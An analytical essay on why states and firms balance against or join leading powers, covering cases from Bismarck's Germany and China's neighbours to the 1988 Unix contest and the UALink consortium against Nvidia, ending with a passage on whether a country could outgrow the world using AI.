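In 1946 the Soviet Union demanded a share in controlling the Turkish Straits, with bases on Turkish soil. Turkey declared it would fight alone if it had to, and joined NATO in 1952. After Stalin's death the Soviet government dropped these demands. Relations slowly improved, helped by Turkish anger at Washington over Cyprus, and by 1978 the Turkish prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, was arguing that mutual confidence with neighbours could protect a country as well as arms could. Soviet forces were far stronger in 1978 than in 1946, yet Turkey feared them less, though it stayed in NATO. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 revived the old suspicions.

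India in the 1950s treated China as a friend. In 1954 the two governments agreed on five principles of coexistence, including respect for each other's territory. They then clashed over their Himalayan border, and in 1962 China attacked and routed the Indian army. During the fighting India begged the United States to intervene. By 1965 it had received $92 million worth of American arms and was also buying from the Soviet Union. China had become weaker in the meantime because the famine that followed its Great Leap Forward had killed tens of millions of people.

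The effect of perceived intentions is harder to isolate for Iran and Pakistan. Iran resisted a Soviet Union that was both strong and openly hostile. It dismissed its Communist ministers in October 1946, eleven days before the United States announced that it would sell Iran arms. Pakistan looked for allies against India, which was larger, next door and in dispute with it over Kashmir.

Walt's account of intentions has the same weakness in all these cases, because researchers often infer a government's fears from its choice of allies. For example, Schweller treats Turkey's late move to the Allied side in the Second World War as joining the winner. In his footnotes to *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt concedes that the move might look like bandwagoning, but says that Turkey was seeking British and American support against the Soviet Union. The same act supports either theory, depending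 on the motive one assigns to it. Some alliances are even harder to classify. In the *Introduction* to his 1987 book, Walt cites Schroeder's view that a state may ally with a threatening power to restrain it.

To show that perceived intentions affected a government's choice, researchers need evidence of what it believed before it chose a side. The 1907 Crowe and Sanderson papers are evidence of this kind, although Britain had already reached its understanding with France in 1904.

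### What makes reassurance believable

Governments will claim to be peaceful whether or not they want to dominate their neighbours because, as Savic and Shirkey put it, benign and aggressive challengers have the same reason to deny hostile intentions. A neighbour can learn about a government's intentions only from an act that would require an ambitious power to sacrifice too much. International relations scholars call such an act a costly signal.

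Suppose a rising power is either satisfied or ambitious, and its neighbours don't know which. If they believe it is satisfied, they won't ally against it, and either kind of power gains 3 from this. An ambitious power loses twice as much as a satisfied one by giving up weapons, because it had planned to use them.

| What the rising power does | Cost if satisfied | Cost if ambitious | Who does it | What neighbours learn |
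|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares peaceful aims | 0 | 0 | Both | Nothing |
| Retires some old bombers | 1 | 2 | Both | Nothing |
| Scraps its bomber force | 2 | 4 | Only the satisfied power | That it is satisfied |
| Disbands most of its army | 4 | 8 | Neither | Nothing |

Only a fairly narrow range of conciliatory gestures distinguishes an ambitious rising power from one with limited aims, and that range shifts with the value of staying unopposed. If that value is 5 instead of 3, an ambitious power will scrap its bombers too, and only disbanding most of the army still separates the two kinds. A rising power gains most from staying unopposed when its neighbours can still stop it but soon won't be able to, so its gestures are the weakest evidence of its intentions during that period.

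It also matters whether the power can reverse the gesture. If an ambitious power can rebuild its bombers within a few years, it may lose only 2.5 instead of 4 by scrapping them. In that case, it will scrap them and wait.

Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union sent some of the clearest costly signals of peaceful intent on record. In 1987 he signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, about twice as many as the United States did. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men and withdraw six tank divisions, the forces Western planners feared most, from Eastern Europe. Western governments became less wary. But the Soviet Union was in decline and had strong reasons to save money, while a rising power has less need to make such concessions.

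Governments don't always read signals the way this reasoning assumes. Yarhi-Milo (2013) used some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare three accounts of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. They may look at its costly actions, at its military capabilities, or, in her own account, at different things depending on their job. She argues that leaders give most weight to vivid, personal information, such as their impressions from meetings, while intelligence agencies count weapons because that is what they have learned to do well. According to a summary of her article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, the documents strongly support her account and give mixed support to the other two.

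Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 convinced that Hitler would keep his word, and he was badly wrong. Margaret Thatcher decided in December 1984 that she could do business with Gorbachev, before he was in power and three years before he gave up any missiles. Both were judging a man they had just met. Rivals may therefore be slower to oppose a rising power with a charming leader, even when its conduct gives them no reason to wait, although their intelligence agencies are less likely to be swayed by his charm.

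Even a correct reading of intentions can go out of date. Savic and Shirkey point out that a sincere government may change its mind as it grows stronger, or lose office to a more aggressive one. They also conclude from their model that uncertainty about a rising power's capabilities causes its opponents more trouble than uncertainty about its intentions. That seems plausible, since a government unsure of a rising power's intentions can still decide how much protection it wants, but if it is also unsure of the power's strength, it can't tell how many partners it needs.

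### Claims that fit accepted rules

The political scientist Stacie Goddard argues in *When Right Makes Might* (2018) that other powers judge a rising one largely by the reasons it gives for its demands. They tend to tolerate gains it can justify by rules they already accept. Appealing to those rules suggests the rising power will stay within them. It also embarrasses opponents, who would have to rally their own public against a principle they profess.

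Goddard's main case is Prussia in 1864. In November 1863 Denmark adopted a constitution that tied the duchy of Schleswig more closely to it, breaking promises it had made to the German powers about a decade earlier. Bismarck demanded that Denmark keep its promises. Other governments could see this as defending treaties, while German nationalists saw it as defending the Germans in the duchies. Austria fought on Prussia's side, and Britain, whose prime minister had hinted that Denmark would not stand alone, stayed out. Two years later Prussia defeated Austria and kept both Schleswig and neighbouring Holstein.

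Some of this has a simpler explanation that has little to do with how Bismarck justified his demands. Britain had a small army and could not get France to help it, and Russia was grateful to Prussia for its help during the Polish uprising of 1863. Goddard's argument is most useful for explaining why Austria helped bring about an outcome that left it worse off.

The 1930s support her argument better, though they are also a warning. Hitler claimed the Rhineland as German soil, and Austria and the Sudetenland as home to people who wished to be German. The peace settlement of 1919 was based on national self-determination, and many people in Britain thought he had a point. In March 1939 he occupied Prague, where he could not make that argument, and within about two weeks Britain had promised to defend Poland.

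The British were wrong to be reassured in 1938. Hitler's claims fitted accepted rules because he first took the places he could justify taking. An ambitious power can usually arrange its demands in that order, and by the time it makes one that nobody can excuse, its earlier gains have made it stronger. A power can offer reasons almost as easily as it can declare peace, though it reveals its intentions when it runs out of good ones.

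### Germany before and after 1890

After 1871, Bismarck told the other powers that Germany had all the territory it wanted. He backed this up by forgoing some possible gains. In 1878 he hosted a congress in Berlin that settled a Balkan crisis, and took no territory for Germany. In the winter of 1887–88 he rejected calls from generals for a preventive war against Russia.

Bismarck's restraint had limits. Germany had taken Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, and France did not forgive it. In 1875 a Berlin newspaper close to the government asked whether war was in sight, and Britain and Russia both warned Germany not to attack France again. The warnings showed that a coalition was possible even against Bismarck, and he seems to have learned that he had to keep his possible enemies apart as well as reassure them. In a memorandum of 1877 he described the situation he wanted, in which every power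 except France needed Germany and their quarrels kept them from uniting against it.

After Wilhelm II forced Bismarck out in March 1890, the new government let the secret treaty of neutrality with Russia lapse, although Russia wanted to renew it. By August 1891 France and Russia had agreed to consult each other if war threatened. Germany's strength cannot have changed much in those seventeen months, so its conduct seems to explain the timing of the agreement. Bismarck was partly responsible too, since in 1887 he had closed the Berlin market to Russian government bonds, and Russia had begun to borrow in Paris.

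German policy became more alarming from 1905, when Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier to challenge French plans for Morocco, partly to break up the new friendship between Britain and France. At the conference that followed, only Austria-Hungary gave Germany much support. During the crisis, British and French officers began to discuss how they would fight together.

Germany had also grown much stronger. By Bairoch's estimates, its share of world manufacturing rose by about three quarters between 1880 and 1913, while France's fell from 7.8 to 6.1 percent. Anyone who thinks states respond to power can argue that the coalition formed when Germany had outgrown its neighbours, and that a more tactful emperor would only have delayed it. This is hard to disprove from one country. The timing in 1890 and 1905 favours Walt, since the other powers moved soon after particular German actions rather than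 after any marked jump in German output.

Bismarck's system also depended on his staying in office. A Russian minister who trusted him completely in 1887 would have been right to do so, but Germany let the treaty lapse in 1890, after he had left office. A state that judges a rising power's intentions by its present leader is also assuming that the next leader will share them.

### China and its neighbours

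In the 1990s and 2000s China gave its neighbours several reasons to worry less about it. It settled most of its disputed land borders, often by giving up part of what it had claimed. In 2002 it signed a declaration with the countries of Southeast Asia promising restraint in the South China Sea, and a year later its officials began to speak of a "peaceful rise". Few neighbours did much to counter it, though its economy was growing at around 10 percent a year.

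Their policies have since moved apart.

| Country | Response | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Balances: a 2022 plan to spend 2 percent of output on defence | Confrontations around the Senkaku Islands from 2010 |
| Australia | Balances: a 2021 pact with the United States and Britain for nuclear-powered submarines | Chinese restrictions on Australian barley, wine and coal in 2020 |
| Philippines | Balanced, turned towards China in 2016, then balanced again | The loss of Scarborough Shoal in 2012, then changes of president |
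| India | Balances partly: arms, and naval exercises with the United States, Japan and Australia | Border fighting in 2020 that killed 20 Indian soldiers |
| Vietnam | Hedges: top-level partnerships with both China and the United States | A Chinese oil rig in waters it claims in 2014 |
| Cambodia | Aligned with China | Chinese loans, and old quarrels with Vietnam and Thailand |
| Pakistan | Aligned with China, its main arms supplier | Rivalry with India |

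What each country has reason to fear from China explains these differences better than China's size does. Cambodia and Pakistan have other neighbours that worry them more. Vietnam fears China a good deal, but it shares a land border with China and has no ally bound to defend it.

Australia has no territorial dispute with China. Its government had already barred the Chinese company Huawei from its mobile networks, and in 2020 it called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China responded by cutting off some Australian exports, which did limited damage to the Australian economy but made Australians' opinion of China much worse.

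The Philippines moved toward China and then back toward the United States, though its strength relative to China changed little. In October 2016 President Rodrigo Duterte announced in Beijing his "separation" from the United States. He also set aside an international tribunal's ruling that July, which had rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China promised billions of dollars in investment but delivered little of it, and its ships continued to press Philippine vessels. In 2021 Duterte fully restored an agreement that lets American troops visit the country. Two years later his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., opened four more bases to them. If China had rewarded Duterte, his successor would have had less reason to turn back to the United States.

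Goddard's argument fits the South China Sea fairly well. China has ratified the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, and a tribunal found that China's broadest claims had no basis under the convention. So its neighbours could oppose it by appealing to rules it had accepted.

Power is still plausibly the deeper cause. China became more assertive from about 2009, as it grew much stronger, and its strength made the assertiveness possible. Australia offers a partial test, because Chinese conduct towards it later improved. China lifted its tariffs on Australian wine in March 2024 and its ban on Australian lobsters that December. Australia kept the submarine plan, and in August 2025 it chose a Japanese design for its new frigates. These decisions would fit a response to China's power, but they would also fit a loss of trust after China used trade as a weapon once. Lifting the tariffs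 was weak evidence that China's intentions had changed, since it could bring them back in a week.

Savic and Shirkey think Southeast Asian states would be unlikely to balance against China if it could irrevocably renounce its territorial ambitions at sea, but they see no way for it to do so. China could come closer than it has by removing the airstrips and missiles from the artificial islands it built after 2013, a step that would take years to undo. If it did that while its economy kept growing, and its neighbours then cut back their arms and alliances, that would be strong evidence for Walt's theory. If they kept arming and allying as before, the evidence would favour Waltz and Mearsheimer. The reverse test, in which Chinese growth slows for a decade but its ships behave as before, may come sooner. A theory based on power predicts that the neighbours would then relax, while Walt's predicts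 much less change.

### American allies in 2025 and 2026

The United States is the established power rather than a rising one, but it is a rare case in which a state's conduct towards its allies changed abruptly while its share of the world's military and economic resources barely moved. Between 2024 and 2026, President Donald Trump put tariffs on allies, suggested that Canada should become the 51st American state, and threatened to take Greenland from Denmark. Any large change in what allies did is therefore unlikely to be a response to shifts in American power.

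In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, Walt (2026) argues that the world's reaction to Trump's threats supports his theory and should surprise nobody. Much of that reaction, however, was talk. In January 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers must act together or fall prey to others. Korolev complains that scholars rarely measure alignment by objective indicators. What governments signed, bought and deployed is a better guide to alignment than their speeches.

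| Date | What allies and partners did | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The EU set up €150 billion in loans for arms, with at most 35 percent of component costs from outside the EU, a few close partners and Ukraine | Away from the United States |
| June 2025 | NATO members agreed to spend 5 percent of output on defence and related needs by 2035 | Both ways, since Trump had demanded it |
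| July 2025 | The EU accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports and promised to drop its own tariffs on American industrial goods | Towards the United States |
| July 2025 | Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces | Away |
| September 2025 | Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed a mutual defence agreement | Away |
| December 2025 | Canada agreed terms for joining the EU's loan scheme | Away |
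| January 2026 | Several European countries sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland | Against |
| January 2026 | Canada cut its tariff on a limited number of Chinese electric cars | Away |

Only the Greenland deployment looks like balancing against the United States, and it was tiny. Trump threatened tariffs on eight of the countries involved and withdrew the threat within days. The deployment resembled the small garrisons that Altman recommends, although its official purpose was an exercise.

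Most of the rest is a response to a different worry, that American protection may end. In *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, Fix and Fiott (2026) describe governments preparing for that possibility. They list the Greenland threat as one cause, along with Trump's ambiguous remarks about NATO and the suspension of all aid to Ukraine, which by October 2026 extended to early warnings of ballistic missiles. They still name Russia as the main source of European insecurity. Governments that arm because the United States may leave are therefore balancing against Russia, which American protection used to deter.

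Rao (2026), in *US allies strengthen middle-power ties on fears of longterm isolationism*, links the new ties among middle powers to the same fear. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed their agreement eight days after Israel bombed Qatar, which hosts the largest American base in the Middle East and got no protection from it. Feffer (2026), in *Another Blow against Pax Americana*, adds Turkey to the states that have learned to rely less on the United States.

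Walt's theory deals more with fear of attack than with fear of abandonment, which Waltz's idea of self-help covers better. But if power were all that mattered, European governments would have worried as much in 2023 as in 2026. They worried more in 2026 because their estimate of American intentions had changed.

Denmark had the most reason among the allies to feel the fear Walt describes, fear of another state's intentions, because the United States had threatened to take its territory. In September 2025 it chose a European air defence system over the American Patriot, but in October it ordered 16 more American F-35 fighters. In December its military intelligence service reported that the United States no longer ruled out using military force, even against allies. So even Denmark was hedging, probably because it still feared Russia more and already flew the F-35.

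Canada, which has no Russian army nearby but has a stronger neighbour that talked about annexing it, also hedged. Rao reports that in September 2026 Carney was open to trade talks with Washington to end the tariff war but would still seek to diversify Canada's ties. About three quarters of Canadian exports went to the United States before the dispute, and no alliance with Europe can change that quickly.

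In Asia the response was weaker still. *The Allies Who Cannot Afford to Quit America* (Le-Thu 2026) describes security partners as careful not to antagonise Trump, and argues that American support remains the most effective deterrent against Chinese hegemony. American soldiers exercised with Philippine and other forces that April as usual. Trump imposed 50 percent tariffs on India in August 2025, and its prime minister visited China the same month for the first time in seven years, but the Indian and Chinese armies still faced each other across the border. These governments compare the threat from the United States with the threat from China, which is closer.

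The American case therefore supports Walt on the direction of the allies' response, but much less on its size. Allies moved away from the United States after its conduct changed, though its strength had not. They moved only a short distance, and many made concessions to keep its goodwill, as Schweller or Powell might have expected of states with few alternatives. The case also gives some support to Levy and Thompson, who expect a sea power to provoke others only by what it does.

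The most useful test will be what Europeans do under the next friendly American president. If they go back to buying American weapons and drop their plans for separate commands, they were reacting to one man's intentions. Weiss (2026), in *Europe's Growing Need for Self-Reliance in Defense Will Outlast Trump*, expects and wants a more lasting shift. He argues for a European-run security bloc that would be "separable but not separate" from NATO, a phrase NATO used in the 1990s. If governments build and pay for one under a president they like, they will have concluded that American intentions can change every four years. Savic and Shirkey make the same point about the intentions of rising powers.

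Stronger opposition would also be easy to recognise. Allies could close their bases to American forces, withhold intelligence, or refuse to sell the machines, made mostly by one Dutch company, that produce advanced chips. Each step would require some sacrifice from the allies and limit what the United States can do. Buying fewer Patriots requires little sacrifice and does little to limit the United States.

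## Alliances of firms against a leading firm

Like America's allies in 2026, firms that rely on a leading supplier often distrust it but still need what it sells. They run smaller risks than states, though, because they can turn to courts and competition authorities, and because a firm that loses usually shrinks or sells itself, and its owners get paid. Digital Equipment Corporation, the second-largest American computer maker of the late 1980s, disappeared in 1998 when Compaq bought it for about $9.6 billion. If states unite because they fear destruction, firms should unite less often and join the stronger side more often.

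### The Unix contest of 1988

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, began developing Unix in 1969. Unix is an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer. A legal settlement with the US government kept AT&T out of the computer business, so it licensed Unix to universities and other firms. *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars* (Salus, 2015) recounts that dozens of companies were soon selling their own versions. Most derived from either AT&T's System V or a variant from the University of California, Berkeley. Programs written for one version often needed changes to run on another.

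AT&T became free to sell computers in 1984. In late 1987 it announced that it was buying a large stake in Sun Microsystems, a fast-growing maker of workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used. Sun would get preferential treatment as AT&T developed new software. Competitors were afraid of Sun, though they hadn't worried much when AT&T favoured its own computers, according to an old Tech Monitor report.

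On 7 January 1988 DEC hosted a meeting of worried firms at its Hamilton Avenue offices in Palo Alto. Three weeks later the firms, known as the Hamilton Group, met a senior AT&T executive without success. In March the group invited IBM, by far the largest computer company in the world, to join. On 17 May, Apollo, Bull, DEC, Hewlett-Packard (HP), IBM, Nixdorf and Siemens launched the Open Software Foundation (OSF) to develop a Unix that would eventually need no licence from AT&T. Each pledged $4.5 million a year for three years and got a seat on the board, according to *UNIX VS. UNIX*, a 1988 magazine article.

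The alliance took a little over four months to form, compared with two and a half years for the one between France and Russia. It was not an alliance of the weak against the strong, since IBM's revenue in 1988 was more than fifty times Sun's and AT&T sold few computers. The members feared what AT&T and Sun could do with software that everyone needed, so the alliance fits Walt's theory of balancing against threats better than Waltz's theory of balancing against power.

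AT&T declined an invitation to join the OSF and helped set up a rival association, UNIX International. PRNewswire's *UNIX International to Guide Development of AT&T UNIX System V* (1988) lists Fujitsu, Intel, NEC, Olivetti, Oracle, Prime and Sun among the association's members. These firms already had major products built on Unix, and membership gave them a say in how System V would develop. AT&T was practising the selective accommodation that Crawford describes among states.

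The OSF may have been a way to win concessions from AT&T. A May 1988 Tech Monitor report suggested it might be a huge bluff to force AT&T to negotiate, noting that its board included the heads of IBM and DEC, an odd choice for a technical standards body. The OSF also promised equal access to specifications and stable licensing terms, the main things its members wanted from AT&T.

Each association grew to about 200 members. By the end of 1989 the OSF had produced Motif, a design for windows and menus that Sun later adopted. AT&T sold its Sun shares, and in 1993 it sold Unix to the software company Novell. UNIX International then disbanded. Sun never got the lasting privileges its rivals had feared, so the coalition achieved its defensive aim. But the OSF dropped several planned products, lost three sponsors, and merged into another standards group in 1996.

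By then its members had a different rival, Microsoft. HP, IBM and Sun were among the firms that agreed on a common Unix desktop in March 1993, four months before Microsoft released Windows NT. The free operating system Linux also gained, partly because a lawsuit by an AT&T subsidiary had slowed development of the Berkeley code for nearly two years. The contest thus helped outsiders, much as the ruin of Qi in ancient China helped Qin.

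Another 1988 contest is a clearer test because the firm being opposed, IBM, really was the leader. IBM had introduced personal computers with a new connector for add-on cards, called Micro Channel, and wanted substantial royalties from firms that copied it. That September, Compaq and eight other makers announced a rival connector that still accepted customers' old cards. Most of the industry never adopted Micro Channel, and IBM abandoned it in the 1990s. The rival connector didn't spread far beyond servers either, but the nine firms only needed customers to keep buying compatible machines. HP, one of the nine, had founded the OSF alongside IBM four months earlier.

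### A model of how firms choose sides

In *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995), Axelrod, Mitchell, Thomas and colleagues tested a model on the Unix contest. They assumed that a firm wants its alliance to be large, because a widely used standard is worth more, but doesn't want rivals in it, especially close ones.

The model's inputs are the size of each firm, a list of which pairs are close rivals, and two weights, α and β. All the firms compete to some extent, so a distant rival in an alliance adds only (1 − α) times its size to the alliance's value for a given firm. A close rival adds (1 − α − β) times its size, which may be negative. An alignment is stable if no firm would do better by switching sides alone. The method is called landscape theory because one can picture each alignment as a point on a surface whose height measures how badly the firms are matched. Each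 switch that benefits a firm moves the system downhill, until it reaches a stable alignment at the bottom of a valley.

In a hypothetical case, A and B are close rivals, and so are C and D. With α at 0.5 and β at 1, a distant rival adds half its size and a close rival subtracts half. There are eight ways to divide the four firms into two camps, counting the one that leaves a camp empty, and only the division of A and C against B and D is stable.

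| Firm | Size | Value of its own side | Value of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 10 | −12.5 |
| B | 30 | 2.5 | −12.5 |
| C | 20 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| D | 5 | 15 | 12.5 |

None of these firms is trying to limit the leader. D would rather ally with A than with B, but C is already allied with A. An opposing alliance forms anyway, with only 35 percent of the total. Size attracts partners in this model, as it does in theories of joining the stronger side, and only rivalry among firms keeps them from all joining one alliance.

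Axelrod and colleagues applied the model to nine firms. Apollo, Intergraph, Silicon Graphics and Sun specialised in workstations, while AT&T, DEC, HP, IBM and Prime sold a broader range of computers. Two firms of the same type counted as close rivals. Of the 256 possible ways to divide the nine, two were stable. Both separated Sun from the other workstation specialists, and DEC and HP from the other broad-range firms. One put DEC, HP and Sun against the rest. The other put AT&T, IBM, Prime and Sun against the rest, and correctly placed every firm except IBM.

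The result is good but not overwhelming. Only ten of the 256 alignments have at most one firm on the wrong side, so two alignments picked at random would have up to an 8 percent chance of including one this close. We can tell from AT&T's stake in Sun which of the two stable alignments to expect, but that fact comes from outside the model.

Misplacing IBM was also the most serious mistake the model could have made, since IBM turned a protest by worried competitors into a serious alternative. The model separated IBM from DEC and HP because they were close rivals. They joined forces because all three feared the AT&T partnership more than they feared one another, and the model has no term for a shared threat. When they announced the OSF, the *Wall Street Journal* noted that nobody there could recall DEC's founder sharing a stage with a chief executive of IBM.

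Axelrod and Bennett had already used the method on states in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993). They measured the size of 17 European countries in 1936 with the Correlates of War index and scored each pair on matters such as border disputes, religion, type of government and past wars. Of 65,536 possible alignments, two were stable. One matched the sides of the Second World War except for Poland and Portugal.

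Galam (1998) objected in *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"* that the landscape model doesn't contain most of the results claimed for it. Axelrod and Bennett (1998) answered in *Response to Galam's Comment* that the model's simulated predictions compared well with real alignments. Both could be right, because a simulation may predict one war well even if the general claims about the equations fail.

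Hatamian's *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players* extends the model to let countries stay neutral or to account for the distance between them. Either change alone moves Portugal out of the Axis camp. A model of firms needs even more flexibility, because a firm can belong to two competing alliances at once.

### When rivals share a partner

Airlines show what determines whether a firm allies with a rival's partner or sets up a competing alliance. Many countries bar foreign takeovers of their airlines, so airlines form alliances instead. Some only sell seats on each other's flights, while others, according to IATA, the airlines' trade association, share the revenue from a route regardless of which one carries the passenger.

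In *Competition within and between networks*, Gimeno (2004) found that airlines' responses to a rival's alliance depended on cospecialisation, or how far the partners had adapted to each other. The study covered the global airline industry from 1994 to 1998. Two airlines might, for example, time their flights to connect at each other's main airports, which would be of little use with any other partner. Such partners may insist on exclusivity, which stops rivals from forming a countervailing alliance with them. Less specialised partnerships are less exclusive, and rivals often share the same partner.

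The best-known sequence of airline alliances fits this finding. KLM and Northwest got US antitrust immunity in 1993 and combined their transatlantic business. United and Lufthansa deepened their partnership, which grew into the Star Alliance in 1997, and American Airlines and British Airways announced oneworld a year later. There was no single dominant airline, so these alliances were responses to one another rather than to a rising power.

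Gimeno's finding also fits the Unix contest, since Sun's privileges were valuable only if other firms lacked them. The finding suggests that a leading firm can avoid provoking a coalition by offering similar terms to everyone, as Nvidia has nearly done.

### UALink and Nvidia

Nvidia is the leading maker of accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. A large model needs many of these chips to exchange data constantly, so the connection between them matters nearly as much as the chips. Nvidia has sold its own connection, NVLink, since 2016. By 2025 it was shipping racks that used NVLink to join 72 of its chips, according to Shilov's *UALink has Nvidia's NVLink in the crosshairs*. Competitors could not use NVLink, so a customer who wanted it had to buy Nvidia's accelerators.

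In May 2024 AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Meta and Microsoft announced a joint alternative, Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink). Broadcom said in a statement carried by TechPowerUp that it was proud to be a founding member. When the group became a formal consortium that autumn, Broadcom was not on the board, but Amazon Web Services and Astera Labs, which makes chips for data connections, were on it, according to TechPowerUp. Alibaba, Apple and the chip-design software company Synopsys later took board seats, when the consortium had about 65 members, TechPowerUp reported. Bowman, who works for AMD and chairs the board, puts membership above 115 by the end of 2025 in *UALink Consortium in 2025*.

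The consortium has produced mostly specifications. The first, described in insideHPC's *UALink Consortium Releases Ultra Accelerator Link 200G 1.0 Spec* (2025), allows up to 1,024 accelerators to work together. At a conference in November 2025, Synopsys demonstrated the technology over copper cables more than two metres long. Version 2.0 followed in April 2026, before any hardware built to version 1.0 had reached the market. It lets the network do some of the computing, according to Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026).

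AMD's first rack-sized AI system, Helios, uses UALink but sends its messages over Ethernet, the ordinary technology of office and data-centre networks. Shilov (2026), in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, warns that this could reduce its performance. The consortium did not write the Ethernet version (INTERNET Watch, *Scale-up Network（6）「UALoE」とは何か*, 2026). In December 2026 the chipmaker Marvell cancelled its native UALink switches, which would have connected the accelerators without Ethernet. Shilov (2026), in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*, quotes Marvell's chief executive repeating an industry saying that Ethernet always wins.

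The UALink standard may fail while its backers find another way to resist Nvidia, because Ethernet can still compete with NVLink. AMD, Broadcom, Marvell, Meta and Microsoft have worked together on Ethernet for connecting accelerators since October 2025, but Nvidia also belongs to that group.

In May 2025, about six weeks after the first UALink specification, Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other firms connect their own chips to NVLink. Its first designs paired another company's processor or accelerator with an Nvidia one. ABI Research, a market research firm, describes UALink as a result of the industry's search for alternatives to Nvidia, but several companies backing UALink soon signed up with Nvidia as well.

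| Firm | Role in UALink | Tie to Nvidia | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Founder | Sells competing accelerators | Balancing |
| Intel | Founder | Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion; Intel to make processors that use NVLink | Close to bandwagoning |
| Amazon Web Services | On the board from 2024 | Plans to support NVLink Fusion in its next Trainium accelerator | Hedging |
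| Astera Labs | On the board from 2024 | NVLink Fusion partner from the start | Hedging |
| Synopsys | On the board from 2025 | NVLink Fusion partner; Nvidia invested $2 billion in December 2025 | Hedging |
| Marvell | Planned native switches, then cancelled them | NVLink Fusion partner from the start | Hedging |

Hedging is the most common response. Astera Labs, Marvell and Synopsys sell parts or tools, so they earn money whichever connection wins. Amazon buys many Nvidia chips but also designs its own, and a credible alternative probably helps it negotiate prices. Intel comes closest to joining the stronger side. It was losing money and had fallen far behind in AI chips, so it had both of the motives that lead states to do this, weakness and the hope of gain. Only AMD has a strong reason to want NVLink to lose, because it sells the chips that compete most directly with Nvidia's.

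UALink may have had some effect even so, if its progress persuaded Nvidia to open NVLink. The timing is consistent with this, and AT&T had made a similar move when it gave other firms a say in System V. But Nvidia had another reason, since its largest customers were designing their own accelerators and might have stopped needing NVLink. Internal Nvidia documents from early 2025 could show which worry mattered more.

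### Cheap alliances

Joining a standards group takes far less commitment than joining a military alliance. In 1988 a company could become an ordinary member of the OSF for $25,000 a year. Firms can therefore form coalitions quickly, but a long membership list is weak evidence of a coalition's strength. That strength depends on how much of their engineering and buying power the members commit, which corresponds to the fraction *e* of the others' strength that reaches the battlefield in a war. If Amazon's next accelerator uses NVLink, Amazon contributes less to UALink than its size suggests.

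A published standard also eases firms' fear that a stronger ally will turn on them after they win. If a firm helped write an open specification, and a contract that courts enforce settles the patent rights, the firm can keep using the specification even if its partners become hostile. This gives allied firms a considerable advantage over allied states.

The members still compete. Each wants the others to pay for the first expensive switch and the standard to suit its own products. The OSF planned to build its Unix on a future version of IBM's, but by the end of 1989 its researchers had chosen a different core, called Mach. UALink's members include firms that sell Ethernet equipment, as well as cloud companies that may be content with cheaper Nvidia products.

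Leading firms can also pay opponents in ways that are rarely open to states. Louis XIV could pay a German prince to stay neutral, but he couldn't easily buy a stake in the principality. Nvidia can invest in a rival, license technology to it or hire its engineers, and the rival's owners may welcome the offer. Regulators' objections helped to end Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm in 2022. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a maker of competing AI chips, and hired its founder and other staff, rather than buying the company. Groq continued to exist, but without the people who had built its chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, puts the word "acquisition" in quotation marks when it mentions the deal.

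## Coalitions against a leading AI developer or an AI system

Nvidia can win over possible opponents because it sells something they all need. A country or company with a large lead in AI itself would have much more to sell, and it might also become too strong to oppose. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Military force is the obvious way to gain one, but a few writers have asked whether a leader could also do so through peaceful growth, before others united against it.

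### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson argues that this is possible in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. His argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do all human mental and physical work. Today a country can spend its output on more machines but can't quickly get more workers. With AGI it could build workers too, and their output could pay for still more workers, so the economy would grow faster as it got bigger.

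His equation for this is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. At any moment the growth rate is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The equation gives infinite output at t = 1/(kY₀), so it can only describe a period of growth that ends when technology reaches its limits.

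If countries grew separately, the biggest would outgrow the others. But Davidson points out that countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so the other countries would form the larger economy if they traded with one another. Suppose an economy's annual growth rate is 0.0004 times its output, and world output starts at 100. The rest of the world would initially grow at 3 percent a year, and the United States, on its own, at 1 percent.

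| Year | United States alone | Rest of the world, trading as one bloc | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 10 | 28 | 107 | 21% |
| 20 | 31 | 188 | 14% |
| 30 | 36 | 750 | 5% |
| 33 | 37 | 7,500 | 0.5% |

The rest of the world can win here without an army or treaty, as long as its members trade openly with each other. If it split into five closed economies of 15 each, the United States would be the largest unit, pass half of world output after 83 years, and have 93 percent by year 99. Trade works like a form of external balancing that takes very little effort, even if the countries that trade don't intend to oppose anyone.

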